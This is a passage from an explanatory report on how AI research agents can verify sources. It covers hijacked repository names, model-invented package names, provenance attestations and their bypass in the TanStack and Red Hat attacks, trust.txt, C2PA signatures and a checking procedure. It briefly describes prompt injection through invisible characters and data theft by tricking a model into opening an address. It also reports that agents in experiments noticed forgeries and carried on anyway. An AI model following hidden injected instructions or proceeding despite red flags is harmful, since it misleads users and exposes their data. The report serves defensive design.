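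GitHub also releases most abandoned account names, though it retires some heavily used combinations of account and project name. This practice created a risk for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, which lets a project authorise a GitHub repository to publish its releases. Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that npm had tied this permission to the repository's name instead of its permanent ID. An attacker who registered an abandoned name could therefore publish under a project's identity without stealing a password. The security company Bloom, which found the flaw, counted more than 1,500 vulnerable packages and said it had stopped a customer's AI agent from installing one of them. GitHub, which owns npm, released a fix on 2 October 2026.

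Links to a particular commit, or saved version, are safer than links to a name. Git, which stores versions on both sites, calculates a commit's identifier from its contents and history, so someone who takes over the name can't in practice put different files under the old identifier. Saraf and Balassiano recommend that developers fetch models by commit, and a research agent can cite them the same way.

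#### Old links in papers

Papers often link to repositories by name alone. *How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?*, a 2023 study of research repositories, found that 4 of 342 repositories linked to publications (about 1%) had disappeared. That count leaves out any repository that an impostor has already taken over, because its link works. There seems to be no published count of such takeovers.

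An agent can look for signs of a takeover by getting a GitHub account's creation date from GitHub's public API and comparing it with the date of the paper that links to the account. An account newer than the paper has probably changed hands, unless the owner deleted and recreated it. An older account proves less, because an impostor can rename an existing account to match the abandoned name.

### Misspelled and invented packages

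A package is a piece of software that developers install by name. Most Python packages come from a registry called PyPI. Neither PyPI nor npm reviews a new user's first upload, so impostors can register misspelled versions of popular names, much as they do with domains.

Attackers also exploit package names made up by language models. A model's response to a coding request sometimes includes instructions to install a package that doesn't exist, and an attacker who has registered that name can supply malware. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

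Spracklen and colleagues (2025) measured how often models invent package names. They had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code in response to programming questions, some from Stack Overflow and others written by a model. They checked the package names in the code against lists of real ones. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, and open-source models invented 21.7%. Of the 205,474 different names the models invented, 81% were each produced by only one model.

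Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. In November 2026, Churilov checked the package names in those answers against the live registries, counting a name as invented only if no package with that name existed when the model generated it.

| Model | Share of package mentions that were invented |
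|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% |

These rates are close to those of the commercial models in the earlier study. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the group, does not show the earlier gap between commercial and open models. The questions had been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make the rates look too low.

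All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of every model in the test. Within about six months, people had registered only 25 of 2,282 invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had already removed as malicious.

Churilov had accidentally left a list of the shared names online for six months, which made it possible to test whether publishing the names attracts attackers. Listed names were no more likely to gain an owner than unlisted ones, but the sample was too small to detect anything except a large effect.

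The models in these experiments answered without searching the web. A research agent can look up a package name and discard it if nothing is there, but a package that exists may still be the wrong one. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the wrong names the study flagged were already on PyPI. These names, such as `pil` and `faiss`, belonged to poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. An agent should take the package's name from the project's own documentation and compare it with the registry entry.

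### How a provenance attestation works

A package's registry entry usually links to a source repository, but the uploader chooses that link, so an impostor can point it at the genuine project. A provenance attestation, a signed statement of where a file came from, is much harder to fake.

Suppose the Northmoor Institute distributes its software on PyPI as `aquifer`. With a system called trusted publishing, a release works like this:

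1. The institute tells PyPI which GitHub repository may publish `aquifer`, and which workflow in it. A workflow is a script that GitHub's servers run to build and release software.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed token that identifies the repository and workflow. The token soon expires.
3. The workflow creates a temporary key and sends the public half, with the token, to Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that ties the key to the workflow.
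4. The workflow calculates the package file's hash and signs a statement containing it.
5. Sigstore records the signature in a public append-only log called Rekor, which works on the same principle as the logs of website certificates. The institute can search it for signatures it didn't authorise.
6. PyPI checks that the signer matches the publisher registered in the first step, then publishes the attestation with the file.
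7. A user's program hashes the downloaded file and compares the result with the signed statement. It also checks the signature, certificate and log entry, and confirms that the certificate names the expected repository.

The institute doesn't have to store a signing key between releases, so nobody can steal one from a laptop. The certificate identifies the workflow in a form that a program can compare. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, gives this example from the JavaScript project undici:

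`github.com/nodejs/undici/.github/workflows/release.yml@refs/heads/main`

The account is `nodejs`, the repository is `undici`, the workflow file is `release.yml`, and the branch (line of development) it ran from is `main`.

Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that PyPI's usual attestation shows which trusted publisher uploaded the file, while npm's provenance also identifies the exact commit and the build process. A plain registry signature only shows that the file hasn't changed since someone uploaded it, so a release uploaded with a stolen password would get the same signature as a real one.

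Attestations often go unverified. Python's *PEP 740*, the standard behind PyPI's attestations, makes no recommendation on whether installation programs should verify them. npm users can check attestations with the command `npm audit signatures`. An agent that can't run programs can still open the attestation on PyPI's site, but it then relies on PyPI to have checked the signature.

#### How many packages have one

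The answer depends on what each source counts. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) examined the latest versions of packages in four registries, while Santos-Grueiro sampled npm packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years. PyPI (2025) counted uploaded files.

| What was counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Packages with an attestation or similar record, in four registries | 2.0–6.6%, depending on the registry |
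| Popular npm packages with regular releases | 51.4% have provenance |
| Randomly chosen npm packages with regular releases | 25.9% have provenance |
| Files uploaded to PyPI in October 2025 | Over 25% came through trusted publishers |

The first figure is low partly because registries contain many packages that nobody has updated for years. An agent will find attestations most often for popular, active software and rarely for code that a small laboratory uploaded once to accompany a paper.

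A missing attestation is therefore weak evidence of fraud, even when earlier releases had one. Santos-Grueiro found that 19 of 188 packages with attested releases later published a stable release without an attestation. A well-known example is version 6.3.1 of `semver`, a package with about a billion downloads a week. A maintainer released this security fix by hand, without provenance. The installation program pnpm has an optional setting that rejects releases with weaker evidence than earlier ones, so it blocks the fix as a "possible package takeover".

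### What an attestation proves

A valid attestation from npm shows which repository and build process produced a file, but not who owns the repository. The impostor with the `northmoor-lab` account could set up trusted publishing in an afternoon and obtain valid attestations naming `github.com/northmoor-lab/aquifer`. But the impostor couldn't normally obtain one naming `github.com/northmoor/aquifer`, so an agent that knows the institute's real account can detect the fake by checking which repository the attestation names.

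An attestation doesn't show that the code is safe either, as attackers demonstrated in 2026 with TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages. On 11 May they published 84 malicious package files across 42 TanStack packages, all with valid provenance from the correct repository. SLSA (2026), the project that defines the provenance format npm uses, describes how they did it:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code from a separate copy of the repository. A badly configured workflow ran the proposed code with the main repository's privileges.
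2. That code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of files that workflows reuse to save time.
3. TanStack's real release workflow later loaded the cache. The planted code then read GitHub's identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish to npm.

The attestations were genuine and named the right repository, workflow and branch, so an agent that checked all three would have accepted the malicious files. One clue outside the attestations was that both workflow runs that published the files had ended in failure, and a failed run shouldn't normally produce a release.

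SLSA argues that stricter build isolation, which npm's built-in provenance doesn't require, would have stopped the TanStack attack by preventing one build run from altering another's cache. The argument is sound for that attack, but isolation would probably not have prevented an attack on Red Hat packages three weeks later. According to Unit 42, the attacker used a Red Hat employee's compromised GitHub account to publish malicious versions of at least 32 packages, again with valid provenance. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* adds that the attacker put a counterfeit release workflow on temporary branches and never touched the protected main branch.

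An agent might have caught the Red Hat releases by comparing the branch named in their certificates with those named for earlier releases. Across many packages, though, this comparison raises too many false alarms. Santos-Grueiro applied it to packages with at least two signed releases, and 75.8% triggered at least one alert, mainly because many projects sign each release from a new branch or tag. Ignoring the branch or tag cut the share to 13.9%, but the check then misses releases signed from an unfamiliar branch of the right repository.

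Such attacks are still uncommon. Santos-Grueiro's census of malicious npm releases from April 2023 to September 2026 covers 4,229 versions, 119 of which attackers sent through a project's own trusted publisher. That share could grow as more projects adopt trusted publishing, which npm made generally available only in July 2025. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reports another case from September.

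Attestations are also useful after an attack. When attackers compromised the Python project Ultralytics in December 2024, their first malicious releases came through its real workflow and had valid attestations. A later batch, uploaded with a leaked password-like token, had none. Nesbitt notes that this difference let investigators tell the two batches apart.

#### Rebuilding and waiting

Someone who doesn't trust a build can repeat it from the public source code and compare the results. Malware added during the build, as in the TanStack attack, should then appear as a difference. Solarin and colleagues automated this for 34,005 packages. Their program completed the process for 50.9% of the npm packages without attestations, and at least the code matched in 52.9% of those, so it verified only about 27% of the npm sample. For crates.io, the Rust registry, the figure was about 65%.

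Most failures had ordinary causes, such as missing source information or a different version of a build tool, so a mismatch does not prove tampering. On the same packages, using attestations to find the source code raised the verified share by only 3.6 percentage points at most.

It is easier to wait before installing a new release. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and found that the malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Refusing any release less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases. A research agent that installs software to reproduce a result can follow the same rule with almost no downside. If it only describes the software, it can name the repository and version and avoid calling the package "verified", which readers may take to mean safe.

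### What preprint servers check

Preprints have no equivalent of a build attestation. arXiv requires new submitters to be endorsed, usually by an established author in the field, and its moderators check that a paper is on topic and looks like scholarly work. bioRxiv, a biology preprint server, screens papers for plagiarism and unscientific or dangerous content. These checks keep out a lot of junk, but they aren't designed to prove who wrote a paper.

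The person who submits a preprint supplies its author list, and the affiliations are part of the paper's text. An outsider with an endorsed account could submit a paper that lists the Northmoor Institute as an affiliation, and the moderators would have no routine reason to ask the institute about it. A real person listed as a co-author might notice and complain, but the submitter could avoid this by inventing the names.

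An arXiv address is good evidence that arXiv hosts the paper, but weak evidence that the paper comes from the institution named on its first page. An agent can say that a preprint "lists the Northmoor Institute as its authors' affiliation" until it confirms the affiliation elsewhere.

### Linking paper, repository and institution

Papers and repositories often link to each other, and each link is worth only as much as the difficulty of creating it.

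| Link | Who can create it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Repository to paper | Anyone with an account | The account holder claims a connection |
| Paper to repository | Whoever submits the paper | The submitter chose that address |
| Package to repository, through an attestation | Someone who controls the repository's release workflow | Where the file came from |
| Institution's website to paper or repository | Someone who can edit the website | The institution accepts it as its own |

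Repositories often link to papers for legitimate reasons, but a link doesn't mean that the paper's authors wrote the code. *Tracking research software outputs in the UK* (2025) describes a study of 20,000 GitHub repositories that cited academic papers. Over half of them implemented methods from other people's papers, and 40% cited the repository owner's own work, so an agent that attributed every such repository to the paper's authors would be wrong more than half the time.

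Links in both directions are stronger evidence than a link in one direction, because an outsider who copies a project can't edit the original paper to link to the copy. But they don't help if an impostor made both the paper and the repository, since the impostor can make the two agree. For example, an impostor could forge a Northmoor preprint that links to `github.com/northmoor-lab/aquifer`, link that repository back to the preprint, and publish a validly attested package that points to the same repository.

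The agent needs a link that the impostor can't create, such as one on the institute's website. On `northmoor.example`, the agent can search the publications page for the preprint and look for a link to the institute's GitHub account. If the site links to `github.com/northmoor`, the agent has reason to doubt a paper that sends readers to `northmoor-lab`. GitHub also lets an organisation prove that it controls a domain by adding a DNS record, then displays a "Verified" badge for that domain. The agent should compare the domain beside the badge with the institute's, since an impostor can verify a lookalike domain.

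Many genuine projects will fail this test. *Science-Software Linkage* (2021) looked at 136 papers whose official repositories cited them. Only 62 of the papers linked to those repositories, and 57 didn't refer to them at all. Some authors publish the code after the paper, and others keep it in a personal account that their university never mentions.

When the institution's site has no link, the agent can check the authors' staff pages or look for one of their earlier papers that cites the account. If it still finds nothing, it can cite the repository under its account name, as "code published by the GitHub account `northmoor-lab`".

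## Publisher lists and signed content for news and documents

Newspaper articles have no equivalent of the DOI record, and neither do many reports by institutes and public bodies. An agent can instead check what organisations declare about each other, look for a publisher's signature in the file, or get the article directly from the publisher.

### Declarations that two sites make about each other

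Many news sites display a press association's badge, but anyone can copy the image. In 2020 Scott Yates, founder of the non-profit JournalList, designed a more reliable substitute called trust.txt. It is a small text file that an organisation posts on its own domain at `/.well-known/trust.txt`.

*Organization Trust Relationship Protocol* (Brown, 2025) sets out the format of a file that organisations post on their websites to list their affiliations. A `belongto` line in a publisher's file names an association it belongs to, and a `member` line in the association's file names the publisher. Other lines link owners to their publications and publishers to their social media accounts. Only someone who controls a website can post the file there, so the file shows that the site's operator made the statement. To confirm the statement, an agent needs a matching entry in the file on the other organisation's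 site.

Suppose the *Northmoor Courier* belongs to the Regional Press Association (both are invented), and an impostor has copied the newspaper's website to a lookalike domain.

| Site | Line in its trust.txt file |
|---|---|
| The real paper, `courier.example` | `belongto=https://regionalpress.example` |
| The association, `regionalpress.example` | `member=https://courier.example` |
| The clone, `northmoor-courier.example` | `belongto=https://regionalpress.example` |

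An agent that reads the clone's file can check whether the association's file lists the clone's domain. It won't, unless the impostor has deceived the association or broken into its website. The check also exposes a sham association that lists the BBC as a member, because the BBC's own file won't name that association.

The agent should compare registrable domains, because Brown's sample files write some addresses with "www" and others without it.

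#### A closed ring

The two-way check fails if one person controls both the publisher and the association. Brown defines an association as any group of publishers "as defined by that group". For the price of 11 domain names, an impostor could create ten local newspapers and a "Valley News Alliance", then have the papers and the alliance name each other. All ten memberships would pass the check. A ring of this size is clearly feasible, since the network that included the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, described earlier, had 37 sites by one count.

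An agent can avoid the trap by starting from an association it already knows and following the `member` lines outwards. It will reach the ring only if a genuine association has admitted one of the false papers. Counting confirmed links doesn't help, because the impostor can create as many as they like. A long path is weaker evidence than a short one, because every step relies on another organisation's admission standards.

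Even a direct link from a known association can lead to an impostor. If the *Courier* let its domain expire, the association's file would still list it, and the domain's new owner could post a matching `belongto` line. The check would pass until someone at the association noticed.

#### How many publishers use it

*trust.txt*, an entry in an online directory of AI data licences, reports that the network had about 3,000 publishers in February 2025. That figure doesn't show how many memberships the associations have confirmed. Brown warns that an unconfirmed claim may lose its value or even count against the publisher.

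Brown's draft, which tried to describe trust.txt as an internet standard, expired in August 2025. In a July 2025 email exchange that Ambur forwarded, an Adobe employee said the specification on the project's site seemed out of date, and Yates replied that it looked "stable and reliable" to him. The format is simple enough that both could be right. Most sites, however, have no trust.txt file for an agent to check.

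### How a signature travels with a file

A signature inside a file can help verify a copy of a report on someone else's server, which Trust.txt can't do because it identifies websites rather than files. The main standard for these signatures comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The standard stores signed information about a file in a block of data called a manifest, which may be labelled "Content Credentials" for users.

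Suppose the Northmoor Institute signs the PDF of its groundwater survey. Under the specification that C2PA (2026) published in January, this works as follows:

1. The signing program calculates a hash of the PDF, leaving out the stretch of the file that will hold the manifest. Without that gap, inserting the manifest would change the hash.
2. It records the hash and the position of the gap in a statement called an assertion. Other assertions can describe how someone created or edited the file.
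3. It lists the assertions in a claim, along with a hash of each one.
4. It signs the claim with a private key and includes the matching certificate.
5. A program that checks the PDF recalculates the hashes, verifies the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted authorities.

If an impostor changes a figure in the survey, the PDF's hash no longer matches the recorded one. Updating the recorded hash changes the assertion, which then doesn't match the claim, and updating the claim invalidates the signature. The impostor could re-sign the altered file with another key, but the certificate would not be the original signer's.

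#### The tool and the publisher sign separately

That certificate may not name the institute. Since version 2.0 of the standard, released in January 2024, C2PA's own trust list has covered certificates for hardware and software, not for people or organisations. An impostor could therefore create a false report in an approved editing program and get a valid signature from it.

The publisher's name comes from a second signature, called an identity assertion, which the publisher makes with its own certificate. An agent that finds a valid C2PA signature therefore still has to check whose signature it is. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, recommends that publishers use both signatures. Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up* reports that an industry summit in Toronto in April 2026 produced a draft statement calling C2PA insufficient without the identity layer. In July 2026, IPTC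 knew of only one commercial signing tool with built-in support for its recommended method.

### The list of verified news publishers

A genuine certificate can belong to a different organisation from the one a reader expects, as Ian Carroll showed by obtaining a website certificate for his own company called "Stripe, Inc". IPTC's Origin Verified News Publishers List addresses this problem for news by linking certificates to organisations that IPTC has checked.

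Under the certificate policy that IPTC (2026) updated in November, IPTC verifies each publisher, and one of five approved certificate authorities confirms that the publisher legally exists and that the applicant acts for it. The name on the certificate must match IPTC's record, and two organisations on the list can't use the same common name. IPTC also refuses certificates that a software vendor uses to sign for several customers, because listing one such certificate would verify all of those customers.

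The list doesn't rate journalism, unlike the journal blocklists discussed earlier. It also keeps certificates after they expire, so that people can check old files, and it can contain revoked ones. A program therefore has to check the signing date and revocation status as well as the list, or it could accept a file signed with a stolen key.

As of November 2026, IPTC's page about the list names eight organisations: the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, Westdeutscher Rundfunk, Deutsche Welle, Agence France-Presse (AFP), France Télévisions, NTB and RTÉ. More are obtaining certificates. All eight are public broadcasters or news agencies in Europe or Canada.

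A listed publisher doesn't necessarily sign much of what it publishes. According to IPTC, France Télévisions was the first news provider to sign its daily output routinely. It has signed its midday and evening bulletins since September 2025 and shows them on a special page of its website. These signatures are useful for checking a video clip, but most research agents cite text.

In February 2026, C2PA (2026) reported that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of its standard. The standard's users include camera makers and AI companies as well as news organizations, so the figure is a poor guide to how often an agent will encounter a signed article.

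### How the standard treats text

C2PA first covered images, video and audio. Version 2.3 of the standard added plain text, and version 2.4 offers three ways to attach a manifest to text, according to Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. Encypher helped write the text specification and sells signing services.

| Method | Where the manifest goes | What can remove it |
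|---|---|---|
| HTML | In the page's head, either in full or as a link | Extracting the article's text |
| Structured text | In a marked block inside a comment or header | Deleting comments |
| Unstructured text | In invisible characters at the end | Filtering out invisible characters |

The third method encodes each byte of the manifest as one of 256 invisible characters, called variation selectors, because they can survive copying and pasting. The manifest in one of C2PA's examples for other files is 4,213 bytes, and one that size would add more than 4,000 invisible characters to an article. A developer may well have set the agent's tools to delete such characters, because attackers can use them to hide instructions to a model.

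Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a discussion paper for the Unicode Consortium's technical committee, object that the method breaks the Unicode Standard's rules for variation selectors, though they concede that C2PA's design is unlikely to disrupt text search or display. C2PA intends publishers to use the method only where no other is feasible, according to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation of a program that implements it.

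### When the manifest disappears

A page extractor usually keeps an article's words and discards the surrounding HTML, including the head and the manifest with it. Keeping the manifest wouldn't be enough, because the publisher signed the original page and the agent now has only the extracted text. The invisible-character method tolerates different encodings of the same accented letter, but the hash will still change if the extractor drops a caption or the agent receives only an excerpt.

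The fetch tool therefore has to check the signature before it extracts the text, then pass the signer's identity to the agent. Anthropic's fetch tool has no documented field for this. PDFs raise the same problem if the tool converts them to text first.

Other software can remove the manifest before the agent's tool connects. IPTC warns that publishers' own content management systems and delivery networks may strip it unless they are configured not to. LinkedIn displays a symbol on images with valid credentials but removes the underlying data from the copy it shows, so nobody can verify that copy independently, and the agent would have to trust LinkedIn's symbol.

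For images and video, a publisher can add an invisible watermark or register a fingerprint calculated from the content. A program can use either one to find a stored copy of the missing manifest. IPTC cautions that both methods produce false matches and miss real ones, and that they can't fully protect against a determined attacker.

A missing signature is stronger evidence of forgery when the publisher signs more of its files. Suppose forgeries never carry the publisher's signature. If the publisher signs 1% of its files, a forged file is only about 1.01 times as likely to be unsigned as a genuine one (1 divided by 0.99). If the publisher signs 95%, the ratio is 20. If platforms then remove half of those signatures, only 47.5% of genuine files arrive signed, and the ratio falls to about 1.9.

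For now, signatures are therefore better at confirming genuine files than at exposing fakes. The signature on a France Télévisions bulletin is good evidence of its origin, even on an unfamiliar website. But unsigned newspaper articles are normal, so a missing signature may not distinguish a Doppelganger clone from the paper it copied.

### Getting articles directly from the publisher

An agent can avoid most of these problems by getting articles directly from a publisher, or from its service for agents, instead of searching the open web. The articles arrive through an API or a continuous feed. The companies on each side establish each other's identity when they sign the contract and exchange access keys. After that, an impostor can't get into the results by copying a page or buying a lookalike domain.

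News agencies were well placed to supply AI companies because they already sold feeds to newspapers. In January 2025 AFP agreed to let Le Chat, the assistant from the French company Mistral, use its news stories. The same month, the Associated Press agreed to supply Google's Gemini app with a feed of real-time news. In February 2026 Microsoft announced its Publisher Content Marketplace, where publishers can set the terms for licensing their articles to AI companies.

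A licence doesn't guarantee that the agent uses the licensed copy or names it correctly. In March 2025 Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the sources. ChatGPT correctly identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, although the newspaper's owner, Hearst, had a content agreement with OpenAI. The test is old, and it didn't measure whether a feed delivered genuine articles. But it is a reason to record which connection supplied each article instead of asking the model afterwards.

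Direct connections also require the developer to check where the connector comes from, because anyone can write a program called "Northmoor Courier search" and offer it to agents. The developer should get the connector through a link on the publisher's own site. A feed can carry material from other organisations, so an article in the *Courier*'s feed may be an AFP story. The agent should cite the publisher given in the article's own record and mention the feed only as the place where it found the article.

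### Do these schemes favour large publishers?

All three approaches could make well-funded publishers look more authentic than small ones. An AI company has more reason to negotiate with a global news agency than with a weekly paper. A certificate for IPTC's list costs hundreds to low thousands of dollars a year, but IPTC expects most of the expense to come from fitting signing into a newsroom's systems, and a two-person newsroom may lack the skills to do that.

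Admission to the list has also been selective. Under IPTC's credential policy (2024), applications were not yet "open", and IPTC gave priority partly according to how easily it could prove an applicant's identity. It acknowledged that this might be easier for its own members, called the requirements potentially restrictive, and expected to relax them. By July 2026 it was inviting any news publisher to apply through a short form, subject to approval. The standard is free to use, and publishers don't have to join C2PA. This is better evidence against deliberate exclusion than against the problem of cost. The eight names on IPTC's page don't yet include a small local paper.

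The designers of trust.txt had small publishers in mind from the start. Yates wrote on a mailing list in 2021 that he chose a plain text file because he was working with "extremely unsophisticated publishers", such as the owner of the *Hays Free Press* in Texas. JournalList later let publishers join free through associations that were already members, according to Alliance for Audited Media's *JournalList Expands Trust.txt Initiative* (2023). The Alliance alone had more than 1,100 audited publishers covered by the offer. A newsroom that belongs to no association still gains little, because no association can list it as a member in return.

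Microsoft says its marketplace is open to publishers of all sizes, though the partners it named at launch included the Associated Press, Condé Nast and Hearst.

The designers disagree about what a missing credential should mean, which may matter more to small publishers than the fees. Brown's draft says software should not treat a missing trust.txt file as a bad sign. IPTC hopes that a missing C2PA manifest will eventually suggest that content "might not be trustworthy". Agents that adopted IPTC's view today would distrust nearly every honest newspaper along with the fakes. Brown's rule is safer until signing is cheap and common, except for publishers known to sign everything of a particular kind.

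IPTC's list is for news publishers, so it doesn't help a research body like the Northmoor Institute. But C2PA's specification lets anyone who runs a checking program keep a private store of accepted certificates. If the institute posted its certificate on `northmoor.example`, an agent's developer could add it to that store, and the agent's tools could then recognise a signed copy of the groundwater survey, whichever server it came from.

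## Combining the checks in a working agent

Few items can go through every check. A newspaper article has no DOI, and most PDFs have no signature. An agent therefore needs a fixed order for the checks that apply, and a rule for what to do when their results conflict.

### The procedure

The procedure below has three possible results. ACCEPT means the agent may name the publisher as the source. UNVERIFIED means it may use the page but shouldn't present the claimed publisher as confirmed. REJECT means it shouldn't use the page.

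```
check(address, claim):       # claim: title, publisher, journal, identifier
    page   = fetch(address)                     # follow every redirect
    host   = parse(page.final_address).host
    domain = registrable_domain(host)           # current Public Suffix List

    if domain in exposed_impostors:
        return REJECT

    if claim.identifier exists:
        record = registry.lookup(claim.identifier)
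        known  = registry.earlier_papers(claim.journal)
        if record or known is missing:
            return UNVERIFIED

        conflicts = 0
        if record.title differs from claim.title:          conflicts += 1
        if record.publisher differs from known.publisher:  conflicts += 1
        if domain is not in known.domains:                 conflicts += 1

        if conflicts >= 2: return REJECT
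        if conflicts == 1: return UNVERIFIED

    else if domain is not in allowlist[claim.publisher]:
        return UNVERIFIED

    if captured_address_signals(host, page):
        return UNVERIFIED

    return ACCEPT
```

The program parses the final address because a link can start on a trusted domain and then redirect to another, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out.

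`known` holds the publisher's name and the domains found in the records of the journal's earlier papers. Without it, the program would accept clones that register their own DOIs, like those with the prefix 10.70706. The allowlist groups domains by publisher, so a report attributed to the Northmoor Institute can't pass by being on the BBC's domain. An entry for a shared host has to include the account, as in `github.com/northmoor`.

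Signs that a domain has been taken over often have innocent explanations, so the last function should require two signs with different causes before it treats the domain as taken over. A long gap in the domain's certificates is weak evidence alone, but much stronger if the specialist journal on that domain has also begun to accept papers on any subject.

| Page | Title | Publisher | Domain | Result |
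|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article on the journal's own site | Match | Match | Match | ACCEPT, if there are no signs of capture |
| Clone that prints a real article's DOI | Match | Match | Conflict | UNVERIFIED |
| Honest copy in a university library | Match | Match | Conflict | UNVERIFIED |
| Clone that registered its own DOI | Match | Conflict | Conflict | REJECT |
| Journal with a new owner and the same site | Match | Conflict | Match | UNVERIFIED |

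The clone with a real DOI and the library copy get the same result, but the agent doesn't need to tell them apart. In both cases it can open the address in the DOI record, repeat the procedure there and cite the original.

Rejecting a page after two conflicts is a rule of thumb, and it will sometimes reject a genuine paper. For example, a journal's new owner may move the site without updating the old records, which creates two conflicts. The procedure can also accept a fake. If an impostor is the first to register DOIs for a print-only journal, the "earlier papers" will also be the impostor's.

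### Starting from the record

An agent that follows the link in a registry record opens an address the publisher chose, so an impostor would have to change the record or take over the publisher's domain to interfere. An address found through a search may come from an impostor, who can keep adjusting the address and page until they pass the agent's tests.

Starting from the record also means the agent doesn't have to decide whether the page from the search was a forgery, which is difficult. Once it has read the groundwater survey on the institute's own site, it can discard that page.

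Checking a source against a record works only if the impostor couldn't have written the record, so the agent should start from the records of the journal's older papers, not from a DOI printed on the suspect page. Even those records can point to an address that an impostor has taken over, so the agent looks for signs of a takeover after the other checks pass.

### False alarms among a million pages

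Suppose a company's agents fetch 1,000,000 pages, 200 of them from impostors. (The 200 is an assumption, since there seems to be no published measurement.) A detector catches 95% of the impostors and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine pages:

- True alarms: 0.95 × 200 = 190
- False alarms: 0.01 × 999,800 = 9,998
- Share of alarms that are right: 190 ÷ 10,188 = 1.9%

For half the alarms to be right, the detector could flag only about one genuine page in 5,300.

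In 2000, Stefan Axelsson described this problem in detecting computer break-ins, as *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) recounts. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar calculation for a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of honest interactions. If one interaction in 100 is an attack, 47.6% of the interruptions stop real attacks, but if one in 1,000 is, only 8.3% do. *PhreshPhish* (2025) tested four phishing detectors on collections with between 5% and 0.05% phishing pages, and all four became less precise as phishing became rarer. Impostors in the example above are rarer still, at 0.02%.

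Low precision is tolerable when there are few enough alarms for a person to review, but not when there are thousands. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019) tested a detector for phishing emails sent from hijacked accounts inside an organisation. In 40 organisations held back for testing, the detector's false positive rate was only 0.00038%, but just 23.1% of its alerts were correct. Even so, 82 of the 92 organisations in the full test had no more than ten false alarms in four months, which a person could easily review.

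An allowlist, by contrast, can fail to verify many genuine pages. If it covers 80% of the 999,800 genuine pages, it accepts 799,840 and leaves 199,960 unverified. It also leaves all 200 impostors unverified, provided none of them uses a captured address. About 99.9% of the unverified pages are therefore genuine, so the label is very weak evidence of fraud, and an agent that rejected every unverified page would lose a fifth of its genuine sources.

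The two methods work better together. The next table assumes that the detector examines only the pages that the allowlist didn't accept.

| Method | Impostors flagged or left unverified | Genuine pages flagged or left unverified | Impostors' share of these pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector on every page | 190 | 9,998 | 1.9% |
| Allowlist alone | 200 | 199,960 | 0.1% |
| Allowlist, then detector | 190 | About 2,000 | 8.7% |
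| Allowlist, then two independent detectors that must agree | About 180 | About 20 | 90% |

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* similarly recommends saving checks for high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. The figures in the table are probably optimistic, because many pages outside the allowlist come from obscure but honest publishers, and a detector may wrongly flag more than 1% of those pages.

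### When two checks count as one

The 90% in the last row depends on the second detector making different mistakes from the first. If both use the same data, they flag the same pages and the share stays at 8.7%. Real pairs of checks fall in between.

Copied records are the simplest example, as with the Scopus errors that spread to other databases. Different models can also repeat the same error. Classmethod's *Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* describes a developer who asked Claude about a limit in Slack's documentation and kept getting an outdated figure, even after switching models and having it investigate again. The fetch tool was probably returning the same stored copy of the page each time.

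Records can also fail together even when none was copied from another. Different people may have written the Northmoor Institute's DOI records, its allowlist entry and a press association's trust.txt file, but they all point to `northmoor.example`. If the institute lets that domain expire, they will all lead to whoever registers it next. A developer can judge whether two checks are independent by asking what an impostor would have to do to defeat both, and the two count as one check if buying a single domain would be enough.

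Independent records also matter when building the allowlist. Before adding a journal's domain, a developer could require two records with different origins, such as the address that its older DOIs lead to and a link from the university that hosts the journal. A homepage link in Scopus and the same link in a database that copies Scopus wouldn't qualify.

### Why the fetch tool should run the checks

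A program compares two domains the same way every time, regardless of the text on the page. If a developer instead writes the whole procedure into the model's instructions, the model has to apply it while reading text that an impostor may have written. Agents in the experiments described earlier often noticed a problem and carried on anyway.

The fetch tool has evidence that the model usually doesn't receive, including the redirects, the certificate and any signature that text extraction would destroy. If the tool rejects a page, it can withhold the text from the model. Otherwise, the forgery could influence the answer even if the model didn't cite it.

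Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, explains that an attacker may try to steal a user's private data by tricking a model into opening an address that contains it. Anthropic's fetch tool refuses addresses that Claude has made up, and Willison considers this the most protective of the tool's rules about which addresses Claude can open. He regards a strict domain allowlist as even stronger.

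The model still has to identify the publisher a page claims to come from, and it may detect that a supposed local newspaper covers only one politician. But the program should attach the result of the check to the citation, so that the model can't omit or soften it.

### What current tools offer

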